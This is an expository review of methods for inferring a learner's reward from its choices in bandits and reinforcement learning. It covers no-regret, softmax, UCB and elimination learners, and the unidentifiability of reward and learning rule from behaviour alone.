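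In *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026) infer a learner's reward from its choices, with the reward modelled as a weighted sum of each option's features. Their observer discards the early rounds, when the learner is mostly exploring, and looks for the weights whose top-ranked option most often matches the learner's remaining choices. It assumes only that, after the cut-off, the learner picks a wrong option with probability below some limit under one half, whatever the options are. The observer therefore doesn't need to know the learner's update rule or exploration scheme.

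A limit below one half means that the learner picks the best option more than half the time in every situation. If the limit is 0.2, for example, it picks the best option at least 80% of the time and any other option at most 20%. Weights that rank the wrong option first in some situation will therefore match the learner's choices there less often than the true weights do. With enough data, the weights that match most often must rank the right option first almost everywhere. Kong and colleagues prove that the reward lost by following these weights shrinks at a rate of about 1/√N over N rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the same rate as for a learner that sees the rewards. In their experiments, the error in the weights also fell to a level comparable to that learner's.

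They argue that standard no-regret learners satisfy the assumption, because each mistake adds at least some minimum amount of regret, so a learner with low regret can't make many. But this only limits the average number of mistakes, and the assumption has to hold in every situation. A learner that always makes a mistake in one rare situation can have low average regret and still violate the assumption, and the observer will then copy the mistake.

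### A learner that settles into softmax choice

When the set of options is fixed, an observer needs the learner to keep revealing information about the worse options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues meet this need by assuming a softmax learner with a constant temperature τ, whose reward estimates converge to the true rewards. The estimates can start out wrong in any way, as long as their total error over T steps is at most some f(T) that grows more slowly than T. They don't assume a particular update rule or learning rate.

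The observer counts how often the learner has taken each action, converts the counts to frequencies p_t(a), and inverts the softmax formula:

R_t(a) = τ [ln p_t(a) − average of ln p_t(a′) over all actions a′].

Subtracting the average makes the inferred rewards sum to zero. Suppose that over 10,000 nights the film viewer watches 7,054 thrillers, 2,595 comedies and 351 documentaries, and that τ = 1. The formula gives rewards of 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67, which correctly places thrillers 1 above comedies and 3 above documentaries.

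Once the learner has tried every action, the paper's proof shows that with probability 1 − δ the error at each step t is at most

(2τ/m) √(2 ln(2|A|(T−1)/δ)/(t−1)) + f(t−1)/(m(t−1)),

where m is the smallest probability of any action, taking the lower of the observed frequency and the learner's eventual probability. The square root covers the observer's sampling error, and the other term covers the learner's own mistakes about the reward. Early mistakes fade as t grows, so old habits do less lasting harm here than they did to the one-step formula for soft policy improvement.

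The guarantee is loose. The viewer watches documentaries 3.5% of the time, so 1/m is about 28. With δ = 0.05, the sampling term is still about 3 after 10,000 nights, as large as the gap between thrillers and documentaries. The actual sampling error in the documentary estimate would be closer to 0.05. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether their bounds are tight.

As with soft policy improvement, assuming the wrong constant temperature changes only the scale of the inferred reward, but the error no longer shrinks with more data. If the observer assumes twice the true temperature τ, its estimate of the viewer's reward for documentaries stays off by 1.67 however long it watches.

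A temperature that changes over time is a more serious problem, because the observer pools choices made at different temperatures. Suppose the viewer has τ = 1 for half the nights and τ = 0.25 for the other half. The pooled frequencies are then about 84.4%, 13.9% and 1.8%, and an observer that assumes τ = 1 infers gaps of 1.8 and 3.9 below thrillers, when the true gaps are 1 and 3. Assuming a different constant temperature doesn't fix this, since the larger gap should be 3 times the smaller and the pooled data make it 2.1 times. This problem arises if the viewer is experimenting rather than making errors, since experiments become rarer over time.

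The paper's results are the same for problems with and without states:

| What the observer tries to match | No-regret learner | Learner converging to softmax choice |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | Proved | Conjectured |
| Softmax policy | Impossible | Conjectured |
| Reward values | Impossible | Proved |

Across both kinds of problem, four cells of the table are conjectures. Only the hardest goal, matching the reward values, has a proof. In a bandit, that proof also gives a weaker guarantee for the best action, since an observer whose rewards are all within e of the truth can lose at most 2e by acting on them. The conjectured bound for the softmax policy is stronger. It grows as √(|A|T)/τ and contains no 1/m, so rare actions would not weaken it. It also doesn't depend on f, but an observer can hardly learn the reward faster than the learner does, so the bound presumably holds only for learners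 that converge quickly enough.

### How many pulls an estimate needs

Guo and colleagues instead assume that the observer knows the learning algorithm but sees only the arm pulls. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) had already defined this inverse bandit problem in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, while studying how to assist a human who is still learning. Guo and colleagues ask how accurately any observer could solve it.

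An arm's reward can influence the learner only through the samples the learner has drawn from it. An observer therefore can't know more about the arm than someone who saw all those samples, and telling apart two possible means that differ by ε takes about 1/ε² samples. Guo and colleagues turn this into a theorem. For any learning algorithm, any inferior arm and any method of estimation, there are two bandits that differ only in that arm's mean reward, and in at least one of them the expected error is at least

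(1/16) · min(1, 1/√n),

where n is the expected number of times the learner pulls the arm. The limit applies even if the observer knows the best arm's reward.

Rewards are hard to infer from a good learner because it pulls an inferior arm only about log T times in T rounds. Halving the limit on the estimation error takes four times as many pulls, so log T must quadruple, as it does between 10,000 rounds and 10¹⁶. The observer does better with a learner that explores more than it needs to. In a simulation with two arms whose means are 1 and 0.5, Guo and colleagues found that the mean squared error was roughly inversely proportional to the learner's regret.

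Many pulls are necessary but not sufficient, as explore-then-commit shows. The learner must also stop pulling an arm at a time that depends on how bad the arm is. Guo and colleagues study two families of algorithms with this property. Both give each arm a confidence width

C = √(2(T^α − 1)/(α n)),

where n is now the number of pulls so far and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the learner explores. As α goes to zero, C becomes √(2 ln T / n), the usual logarithmic choice.

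In successive arm elimination, the learner pulls all the remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once its average reward trails the best by 2C. The shortfall must therefore be close to 2C at the arm's last pull. The observer can compute C from the pull counts, so it uses 2C as its estimate of the gap. With T = 10,000 and logarithmic exploration, the estimated gap is 0.50 for an arm dropped after 300 pulls and 0.25 for one dropped after 1,200.

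An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) learner never permanently stops pulling any arm. In each round it pulls the arm with the highest sum of average reward and confidence width. The observer looks for the last time the learner pulled the inferior arm and later returned to the best one. Around then the two sums were nearly equal, so the difference in average reward must have been close to the difference in widths. If the learner had pulled the inferior arm 100 times and the best arm 6,000 times, the widths would be 0.43 and 0.06, and the estimated gap would be 0.37.

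Guo and colleagues prove that both estimators have an error of order √(log n / n), which matches their lower bound except for the logarithm and a constant factor.

*One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to actions with shared features, so the learner also learns about other actions from each pull. The error can then shrink much faster, at a rate between T^(−1/4) and T^(−1/2) for suitably smooth sets of actions. But the observer must know even more: the best action and its reward, the learner's algorithm (phased elimination) and its parameters, and which actions remained in each phase.

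### Reading one algorithm as another

Elimination and UCB learners are similar algorithms with similar regret, but an observer that confuses them infers very different rewards. An elimination learner pulls all its remaining arms equally often, so when it pulls an inferior arm for the last time, that arm's confidence interval is as wide as the best arm's. An observer that applies the UCB formula estimates the gap as the difference between these widths, so it infers a gap of about zero for every arm, whatever the true gaps are. The arm that lasted for 300 pulls, with a gap of about 0.50, seems as good as the best arm.

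This observer could at least notice that something is wrong, because a UCB learner with two equally good arms would keep returning to both and would not pull one of them thousands of times in a row.

The opposite mistake, applying the elimination formula to a UCB learner, is harder to notice. For the UCB learner with 100 and 6,000 pulls, the formula gives a gap of 0.86 instead of 0.37. Suppose the same learner had pulled a third arm 1,000 times when it last switched away from that arm, with the best arm still at about 6,000 pulls. The formula gives a gap of 0.27 for the third arm instead of 0.08. The observer ranks the arms correctly, but thinks the worst arm's gap is about 3 times the third arm's when it is nearly 5 times.

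Guo and colleagues also consider an estimator that doesn't require knowing the learner's algorithm. Since good learners pull an inferior arm about (log T)/Δ² times, where Δ is its gap, the observer could estimate the gap as C₀√(log T / n) for some constant C₀. But the right constant depends on the algorithm. The formulas above imply about 1.4 for a logarithmic UCB learner over a long run, and about 2.8 for an elimination learner. An observer that uses 1.4 for both will estimate the elimination learner's gaps at about half their true size, and more data won't help because the error is a fixed fraction of the gap. Guo and colleagues add that the constant can differ between arms, in which case even the relative sizes of the estimated gaps are wrong.

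They tested this estimator on a UCB learner with two arms and a gap of 0.5, which is the closest they come to reporting a simulation with an unknown exploration setting. They tried values of C₀ from 0.2 to 1.5 and compared the results with those of their own estimator, which uses the learner's actual widths. If the correct C₀ is 1.4, using 0.2 gives an estimate of about a seventh of the true gap.

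### Assuming the wrong amount of exploration

An observer may know the algorithm but not how much the learner explores. Guo and colleagues don't simulate a wrong α, but the effect can be calculated from their formulas. Suppose the learner explores logarithmically over T = 10,000 rounds while the observer assumes α = 0.5. The true value under the square root is 2 ln(10,000)/n, or 18.4/n, but the observer uses 2(100 − 1)/(0.5n), or 396/n. This is 21.5 times too large, so the observer overestimates every width, and therefore every gap, by a factor of √21.5, or about 4.6.

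The factor is the same for all arms, so their order and the proportions between their gaps are right. Guo and colleagues make this point about unknown constants in general, and say that relative comparisons are enough for many applications. The factor does depend on the length of the run, however:

| Rounds | Observer assumes α = 0.15 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
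| 10,000 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 12.0 |

The observer overestimates the gaps of a logarithmic explorer by these factors. The error grows with the length of the run, even though one would expect more data to reduce it.

Sometimes the observer can tell from the estimates that the assumption about exploration is wrong. Guo and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no gap can exceed 1, and an estimate of 1.16 for a true gap of 0.25 must be an error. But if the learner uses α = 0.5 and the observer assumes logarithmic exploration, the estimated gaps are 4.6 times too small, so they stay within the possible range and don't reveal the error.

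An error of scale matters when someone compares a gap with a quantity from another source. For example, a film service might weigh a viewer's preference for thrillers against the cost of licensing them, or compare two viewers. If both viewers have the same tastes but one explores with α = 0.5 and the other logarithmically, a service that assumes the same α for both will conclude that the viewer who explores more cares 4.6 times less about what they watch.

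The observer can rely on the inferred order of the arms only if the learner treats all arms alike. Suppose a UCB learner makes each arm's width proportional to the noise in that arm's rewards, but the observer assumes a noise level of 1 for every arm. Arm B's mean reward is 0.2 below the best arm's and its noise level is 0.5, while arm C's mean is 0.3 below and its noise level is 1. Ignoring the small width of the best arm, the learner pulls B about 115 times and C about 205 times. The observer then infers gaps of 0.4 for B and 0.3 for C, and wrongly ranks C above B. Ranking the arms by their pull counts gives the same wrong order.

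### Settling for the learner's beliefs

Guo and colleagues leave learners that randomize their choices as an open problem. The best-known example is Thompson sampling, in which the learner keeps a probability distribution for each arm's mean reward, draws one value from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, handle such learners without knowing the exact algorithm, but they recover the gaps that the learner believes in at each moment, not the true rewards.

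Their observer compares the learner with a reference algorithm that pulls arm a with probability

v((μ_a − k)/σ_a),

where μ_a is the learner's current estimate, σ_a is its uncertainty, v is a fixed S-shaped function such as the normal distribution function, and k makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applying the inverse of v to each probability and multiplying by σ_a gives μ_a − k, and k cancels when the observer subtracts one arm from another. The uncertainties depend only on the pull counts, the reward noise and the learner's initial uncertainty, and the observer must know the last two.

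Suppose a learner has pulled each of two arms 25 times, with a noise variance and an initial variance of 1, and now picks arm 1 with probability 0.7. Its uncertainty about each arm is 0.196, and the formula with the normal distribution function gives a believed gap of 0.21. If the learner is actually using Thompson sampling, the same probability corresponds to a gap of 0.15, so the observer has overstated the gap by a factor of √2. This is the largest the error can be with two arms, and the factor falls towards 1 as the two uncertainties become more unequal.

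Petriconi and colleagues prove a more general result. If the learner's choice probabilities are always within ε of the reference algorithm's, and its believed gaps within ε̃, then the average error is at most ε̃ plus a term proportional to ε. The multiplier on ε grows quickly as the probabilities approach 0 or 1, where very different gaps produce almost the same behaviour. The observer therefore uses only rounds in which both the pulled arm and the learner's most-pulled arm had a reasonable chance of being chosen, and the error is averaged over only those rounds. Such rounds become rare as the learner settles on an arm.

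In simulations, inverting the choices with the wrong function v gave a nonzero but bounded error. The results include only runs in which the learner's probabilities stayed within 0.2 of the reference algorithm's, so they support robustness to moderate mismatches but don't test larger ones. In one test, with eight arms and the Maillard sampling algorithm, only three runs met this condition.

Petriconi and colleagues had the observer assume an initial variance for one arm that was between a quarter and four times the true value. The resulting error was largest early on and generally shrank as the learner gathered data, because the initial variance affects the uncertainty σ less after more pulls. By the formula for σ, assuming four times the true variance raises σ from 0.71 to 0.89 after one pull, but only from 0.196 to 0.199 after 25.

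The observer also needs the learner's choice probabilities, and one pull per round is not enough to estimate them. In the main experiment on this problem, the learner kept its policy fixed for batches of 500 to 2,000 rounds, which few people do when they learn.

### Declaring how badly the learner can do

Kim and colleagues need no model of exploration. They assume several imperfect demonstrators, each with a fixed policy and a declared upper bound on how far that policy falls short of the best one. A reward is feasible if, under that reward, no demonstrator falls short by more than its bound. Each new demonstrator can only narrow the set of feasible rewards.

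These demonstrators don't learn, but a learner's policies at different stages could be used in their place. For a no-regret learner in a bandit, the bound is known in advance, because the learner's average policy over T steps falls short of optimal by at most f(T)/T.

Kim and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one of them. They measured the gap, under the recovered reward, between the best possible return and the return of the truly optimal policy. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this gap fell from 0.389 to 0.043. For a maximum-entropy method, which assumes softmax-like behaviour and tends to reward whatever the demonstrators do often, the gap fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

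Upper bounds can't exclude the constant reward, so Kim and colleagues choose, from the feasible set, the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy, such as choosing at random. The reward they choose depends heavily on the declared bound. For example, suppose the film viewer's softmax policy (71%, 26% and 4%) is the only demonstrator and random choice is the baseline. The method requires rewards to add up to 1, so the true reward is scaled to (0.6, 0.4, 0), and the viewer falls short of the best policy by 0.073.

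| Declared bound | Recovered reward (thrillers, comedies, documentaries) |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | (0.52, 0.48, 0) |
| 0.073 | (0.60, 0.40, 0) |
| 0.15 | (0.74, 0.26, 0) |
| 0.30 or more | (1, 0, 0) |

With exactly the right bound, the method recovers the reward perfectly, though partly because documentaries really are worth 0 to this viewer. A looser bound exaggerates the preference for thrillers, while a tighter one understates it and excludes the true reward. The bound acts much like the temperature in a softmax model, since it limits how much reward the viewer can lose by not choosing thrillers.

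When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring validation performance and how badly the constraints are violated. In the viewer's case, every bound in the table leaves some feasible reward, so we can't use constraint violations to identify the right bound.

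## Why behaviour alone cannot identify both the reward and the learning rule

Every observer described so far assumes something about the learner, such as its update rule, its temperature or a limit on how badly it performs. Behaviour alone isn't enough to infer these things along with the reward, however much data the observer has. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed this for agents with a fixed policy in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and their argument extends easily to learners.

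### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains everything about how the person pursues what they want, including their biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They set aside the problem of limited data by assuming the observer knows π exactly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

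They prove that for every policy π and every reward R, there is some planner p with p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. The observed behaviour therefore rules out no reward.

This makes it risky to act on an inferred reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues, which shows that any policy an assistant follows will, under some reward, lose at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under the worst reward. The loss is how far a policy falls short of the best one. With two film genres and rewards between −1 and 1, a service can lose at most 2 per night. If it recommends each genre half the time, it loses 1 per night on average when the viewer loves one genre and hates the other. Any other mixture loses more than 1 under one of these two extreme tastes.

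### Why simplicity doesn't help

Results like this usually depend on giving absurd explanations as much weight as sensible ones, and the usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. They give three absurd pairs that are almost as simple as any pair can be.

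Consider a viewer who means to be in bed by eleven but always starts another episode. These explanations all predict the viewer's behaviour perfectly:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner returns π regardless.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the viewer actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else. The planner is greedy, meaning that it picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
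- The reward is −1 for whatever the viewer actually does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

If we assume the viewer is a greedy planner, then they want to start another episode at eleven, and every other apparent mistake they make is also what they want.

The complexity argument compares these pairs with the policy itself. For any compatible pair, applying p to R generates π, so π is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. A short program can also turn π into any of the three absurd pairs, so each of them is at most a constant c more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Even if the true pair were the simplest, the absurd ones would be only slightly more complex. The constant depends on the programming language, and the argument assumes a language in which basic operations, such as negation and finding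 the largest number in a list, are short.

By the same reasoning, behaviour cannot distinguish a reward R from its negative when the planner is unknown. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), so (−p, −R) fits the behaviour whenever (p, R) does, and the two pairs differ only by a couple of minus signs. Suppose an observer halves an explanation's prior probability for every extra bit of length. If one pair is 3 bits shorter, the observer favours it by 8 to 1, and no further behaviour will change those odds. Which pair is shorter depends on the programming language, so the shorter one may be false.

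Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time doesn't exclude the planner that ignores its reward, because that planner takes hardly longer to run than π. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone doesn't exclude the zero reward, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone doesn't exclude the greedy planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could still combine them, using one pair in some situations and another pair in the rest.

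The paper also makes a stronger claim, that a reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A pair is reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, so it has to describe people's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for something. A reasonable pair would have to specify how large this effect is and account for why it seems larger for chocolate than for wine. The paper argues for this claim but leaves it as a conjecture.

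The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that the submitted version had not justified this assumption. The reviewer also noted that nothing limited the size of the constant, and that being "among the simplest" means little if the constant is large. After the authors replied, the reviewer found their explanation of the assumption convincing and raised the score.

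Showing that the reasonable pair is complex also doesn't show that it is more complex than the alternatives. Human behaviour is itself complex, and the shortest program that generates it might work by computing what a person wants and how they go about getting it, in which case the conjecture would be false. A parallel argument would suggest that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the initial conditions of the universe, because a "law" that lists every event fits perfectly too. Kosoy, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a research programme for a mathematical theory of agents, also rejects Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion and argues that behaviour can be enough to ascribe a goal to an agent.

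The sign flip doesn't depend on the conjecture. It requires only that negation adds little complexity.

### From planners to learning rules

There seems to be no published version of the theorem for learners, so what follows is a direct adaptation. Replace the planner with a learning rule ℓ that takes a reward R, a starting state q₀ and a history h_t, and returns the learner's next policy:

π_t = ℓ(R, q₀, h_t).

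The starting state contains the learner's initial estimates and beliefs, and the history contains everything it has done and seen so far. The rule ℓ combines the update rule, the learning rate and the exploration scheme. Armstrong and Mindermann's framework covers this case because it allows the state to include the whole history. A learner is then an agent with a single policy that specifies what to do after every possible history.

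Suppose the observer knows the learner's policy π_t for every history. For any reward R, a learning rule that ignores R and returns π_t reproduces the entire learning trajectory. The greedy explanation also works here if the reward can depend on the history. Under this explanation, a viewer who tries two documentaries and never watches another learned nothing about documentaries and wanted all along to watch exactly two. If the learner chooses at random and gives every action a positive probability, we can set the reward for each action a to ln π_t(a) and assume the learner chooses by softmax with τ = 1, without looking ahead. This reproduces the learner's behaviour because the softmax of ln π_t is π_t.

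The sign flip is even simpler. A gradient learner with reward weights ω updates its parameters by

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η J_t ω = θ_t − η J_t (−ω).

Gradient ascent on R is therefore the same calculation as gradient descent on −R. Changing the environment changes J_t, but the two updates remain equal, so both explanations predict the same behaviour in every environment.

Other learners have their own versions of this flip. For soft policy improvement, the flip replaces τ with −τ. For Q-learning, the flipped learner starts from −Q₀, receives −r, uses the minimum over next actions instead of the maximum, and prefers actions with low estimates. Its estimates are always the negatives of the original learner's, so it makes the same choices. An observer that fits η or τ along with the reward has to assume that the parameter is positive, because a negative value fits the data equally well.

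An example of the flip is the apple-and-banana learner in Giles and Chan's paper, which tends to repeat an action that has just produced an apple. Either it likes apples and repeats actions whose results it likes, or it dislikes apples and repeats actions whose results it dislikes. Changing how often the fruits are swapped doesn't help to show which explanation is right.

### The learner's starting beliefs

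An observer that knows the learning rule exactly may still not know the learner's starting estimates. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proves that, for Q-learning, changing these estimates can have exactly the same effect as changing the reward.

Take any function h of the state. Learner A starts with estimates Q₀(s,a) and receives the shaped reward r + γh(s′) − h(s). Learner B starts with Q₀(s,a) + h(s) and receives only r. Suppose both have the same experience, and B's estimates are still higher than A's by h. Then A's surprise is

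r + γh(s′) − h(s) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a),

and B's is

r + γ[max Q(s′,a′) + h(s′)] − [Q(s,a) + h(s)],

where Q stands for A's estimates. These are equal, so both learners change their estimates by the same amount and B's stay higher by h. Since h(s) is the same for every action in a state, softmax and ε-greedy learners choose in the same way with either set of estimates.

This equivalence requires both learners to have the same sequence of experiences. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls this unrealistically strict, but the requirement is always met when an observer compares two explanations of a single history.

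Giles and Chan's observer could tell shaped rewards apart, but it knew that every estimate started at zero. An observer that also had to infer a Q-learner's starting estimates would lose this advantage. The learner's first choices will show whether it starts out expecting more from one action than from another in the same state, but not whether it expects more from the state as a whole.

Shaping at least preserves the best policy in the environment where the observer watches the learner, but unknown beliefs about the world can leave the reward much more ambiguous. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Her very strong hand loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely from the cards alone, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and be judging Bob's hand from the cards, or she may want to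 lose to Bob, to flatter him, and be judging his hand from his confidence. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, but each leads her to call when combined with the corresponding belief about Bob's hand.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that the behaviour of any system that turns inputs into outputs is optimal under at least one combination of goals and beliefs, though that combination may be trivial. Usually there are many such combinations. If one fits the system's complete policy at the start, a suitably updated version fits the policy that remains after each new observation, so watching the system revise its beliefs doesn't provide a separate test of which combination is right. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might take, given that many world models will fit its behaviour.

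### What more data can exclude

More data can help if the observer assumes that the learner follows one fixed rule. The slow two-armed learner, for example, can't be a soft improver with a fixed reward, because its policy keeps changing after the first step. If the list of candidate rules is short, a long trajectory may rule out all but one. But no trajectory, however long, can distinguish gradient ascent on R from gradient descent on −R, because both make the same updates.

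An observer who knows that an agent is optimal can infer its reward well by watching it in many environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments, which removes all ambiguity about the reward except for superficial differences such as its scale.

When the learning rule is unknown, observing the learner in many environments rules out explanations that would have to change from one environment to the next. A rule that replays a fixed recording of the learner's behaviour in one maze fails once someone moves a wall and the learner takes a different route. A reward for repeating that behaviour also fails if the reward must stay the same in the new maze. But a rule that takes the environment as an input can contain a complete copy of the real learner, including its true reward, and ignore the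 reward that the observer attributes to it. This explanation is contrived, but it fits the learner's behaviour in every environment.

Other situations can help to tell the two accounts of Alice apart. If she can see Bob's cards, she will play differently depending on whether she wants money or wants to lose. This assumes that she plays to get what she wants. If she wants to lose but always picks the move that serves this aim worst, she will play every hand like someone who wants money.

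Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, make the same point about planners: even if an agent uses one planner in all its tasks, an optimal agent with reward R can pass for one that minimises −R. They also ran simulations in which a neural network learned the planner and the rewards together from 8,000 demonstrations in grid worlds. The agents here had fixed planners and were not learning. For an optimal agent, they compared a network that started out imitating optimal behaviour with one that had no such start:

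| | Started near optimal | No such start |
|---|---|---|
| Actions predicted correctly after the walls moved | 64% | 72% |
| Share of the maximum reward earned using the inferred reward | 88.5% | 2.6% |

The network without the start predicted the agent's behaviour in new environments better, but the reward it inferred was almost useless. Good predictions, even in new environments, are therefore poor evidence that the inferred reward is right.

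### Assuming that the learner improves

The direction of learning resolves the sign flip only if we assume that the learner is improving, which is itself in question. Under that assumption, a learner that gets better at obtaining R, and so worse at obtaining −R, must want R. But suppose someone goes from one cigarette a week to twenty a day. They may have discovered how much they enjoy smoking, or a habit may have pulled them away from what they want. If we assume that learners improve, we have to choose the first explanation, but the cigarette counts fit both.

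The assumption rules out −R but leaves many other rewards possible. In the driver example, the braking and lane-keeping parameters each rose after a day's practice. If both changes were improvements, both reward weights must be positive. Weights of (1, 100) and (100, 1) both meet this condition, so the observer cannot tell which skill matters more to the driver.

Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, show why improvement alone says so little. Let Δ be a small change in the learner's parameters, and let v be the gradient of some score. If the change raises the score, then vᵀΔ > 0, and we can define

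M = vvᵀ/(vᵀΔ) + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ,

where the vectors uᵢ span the directions at right angles to Δ. Multiplying M by Δ removes the sum and leaves v, so Δ = M⁻¹v. Since M is symmetric and positive definite, this is a step of natural gradient ascent, a standard method that follows the gradient after stretching some directions of the parameter space and shrinking others.

Any reward whose expected return rose can therefore be paired with a reasonable learning rule that explains the step. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, one step usually rules out half of the possible directions for the weights, and the true direction and its negative always lie in opposite halves. More steps can rule out more directions if they carry information about different features, but in the driver's case two steps still leave a quarter of the directions.

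The table compares the main kinds of explanation. The last column applies to a single trajectory on which the return under R rose.

| Explanation | Fits one trajectory | Fits many environments | Fits if the learner must improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule, reward R | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed recording, any reward | Yes | Usually not | If the return under that reward rose |
| Hidden copy of the learner, any reward | Yes | Yes | If the return under that reward rose |
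| Reversed rule, reward −R | Yes | Yes | No |

No-regret learning is a stronger assumption of the same kind, because it also requires the learner to end up close to the best policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that any guarantee about the inferred reward needs some assumption about how the learner learns and chooses.

### Other ways to choose between explanations

Most methods consider only a small class of learning rules, such as gradient ascent with a positive learning rate. This removes the sign flip and the absurd explanations, but the true rule may not be in the class. Skalse and Abate consider it practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture how human preferences lead to behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Hong and colleagues that, in problems with continuous actions, even an arbitrarily small error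 in the behaviour model can lead to an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

Findings from psychology can restrict the learning rule less rigidly, by making some rules more probable than others. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Both explanations fit the behaviour, but people are known to underestimate how long tasks take, which favours the first. However, evidence about how people learn often depends on an assumption about rewards. For example, an experimenter who pays participants for points and estimates their learning rates from their choices is assuming that they wanted the points.

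An observer can also make this assumption openly, by first watching the learner in tasks where the reward is known. If the learner moves towards the known reward, this rules out the reversed rule. Shah and colleagues trained a network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards and then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. Averaged over twelve kinds of simulated agent, acting on the inferred rewards earned 89.5% of the maximum, compared with 79.7% under an assumption of softmax choice and 67.0% under an assumption of optimal behaviour. They warn that people may have different biases in different kinds of task, so what the network learned from one kind may not hold for another.

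Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. They prove that with enough data this gives the best possible estimates, if the behaviour comes from the same distribution in training and in use. For learners, the training examples must therefore have a similar mix of learning rules, starting beliefs and stages of learning to the cases where the network will be used. A network trained on experienced viewers could easily infer the wrong rewards for a beginner.

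Looking inside the agent would add evidence that behaviour can't provide. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice, one that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and one that estimates it from Bob's behaviour. Both programs call in this hand, but a reader of the code can tell which Alice wants money. This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no named variables.

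Armstrong and Mindermann recommend stating what they call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that don't come from observation. They point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Since the theorem also applies to human observers, people must already share such assumptions.

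In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong adds that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences rather than to predict what people will do. A film service that only needs to predict what a viewer will choose tomorrow can use any explanation that fits, because they all make the same prediction. To recommend something the viewer will enjoy, it has to choose between the explanations.

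## Simulation tests in which the observer assumes the wrong algorithm

Most observers assume one learning rule and treat it as close enough to the true one. Researchers can test this in simulation, because they choose the learner's reward and algorithm and can see what reward an observer recovers when it assumes a different algorithm.

### Four learners in a grid world

Jacq and colleagues tested their observer on learners that cross a small grid to reach a goal. The observer always assumed soft policy improvement with τ = 0.7. One learner did use soft policy improvement, but with τ = 0.3. Another used soft value iteration, which updates its value estimates one step at a time and never fully evaluates its current policy. A third used Q-learning with softmax choice. The experimenters generated the fourth learner's policies by moving in random steps from the uniform policy towards the optimal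 one, so it didn't learn from rewards.

The observer saw 1,000 state–action pairs from each policy. The experimenters then took the best policy for the recovered reward, scored it under the true reward, and averaged the scores over ten runs. The highest possible score is 5.68.

| True learner | Improvements observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score | Observer's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
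| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 ± 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 ± 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 3.65 ± 0.78 | 2.03 |
| Random improvement | 10 | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 3.95 ± 0.49 | 1.73 |

Jacq and colleagues conclude that their method is "rather agnostic" to the learner's algorithm, and that the observer does at least as well as the learner in every case. The Q-learning row only weakly supports this. The observer's average score was 0.34 below the learner's. If the spreads are standard deviations, the difference has a standard error of about 0.37, so the two could be equal, but the observer could also be about a point worse.

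An observer can match a mediocre learner without scoring well. The observer fell short of the highest possible score by twice as much when learning from the Q-learner as when learning from the soft improver, even though it saw 50 improvements from the Q-learner and only 3 from the soft improver.

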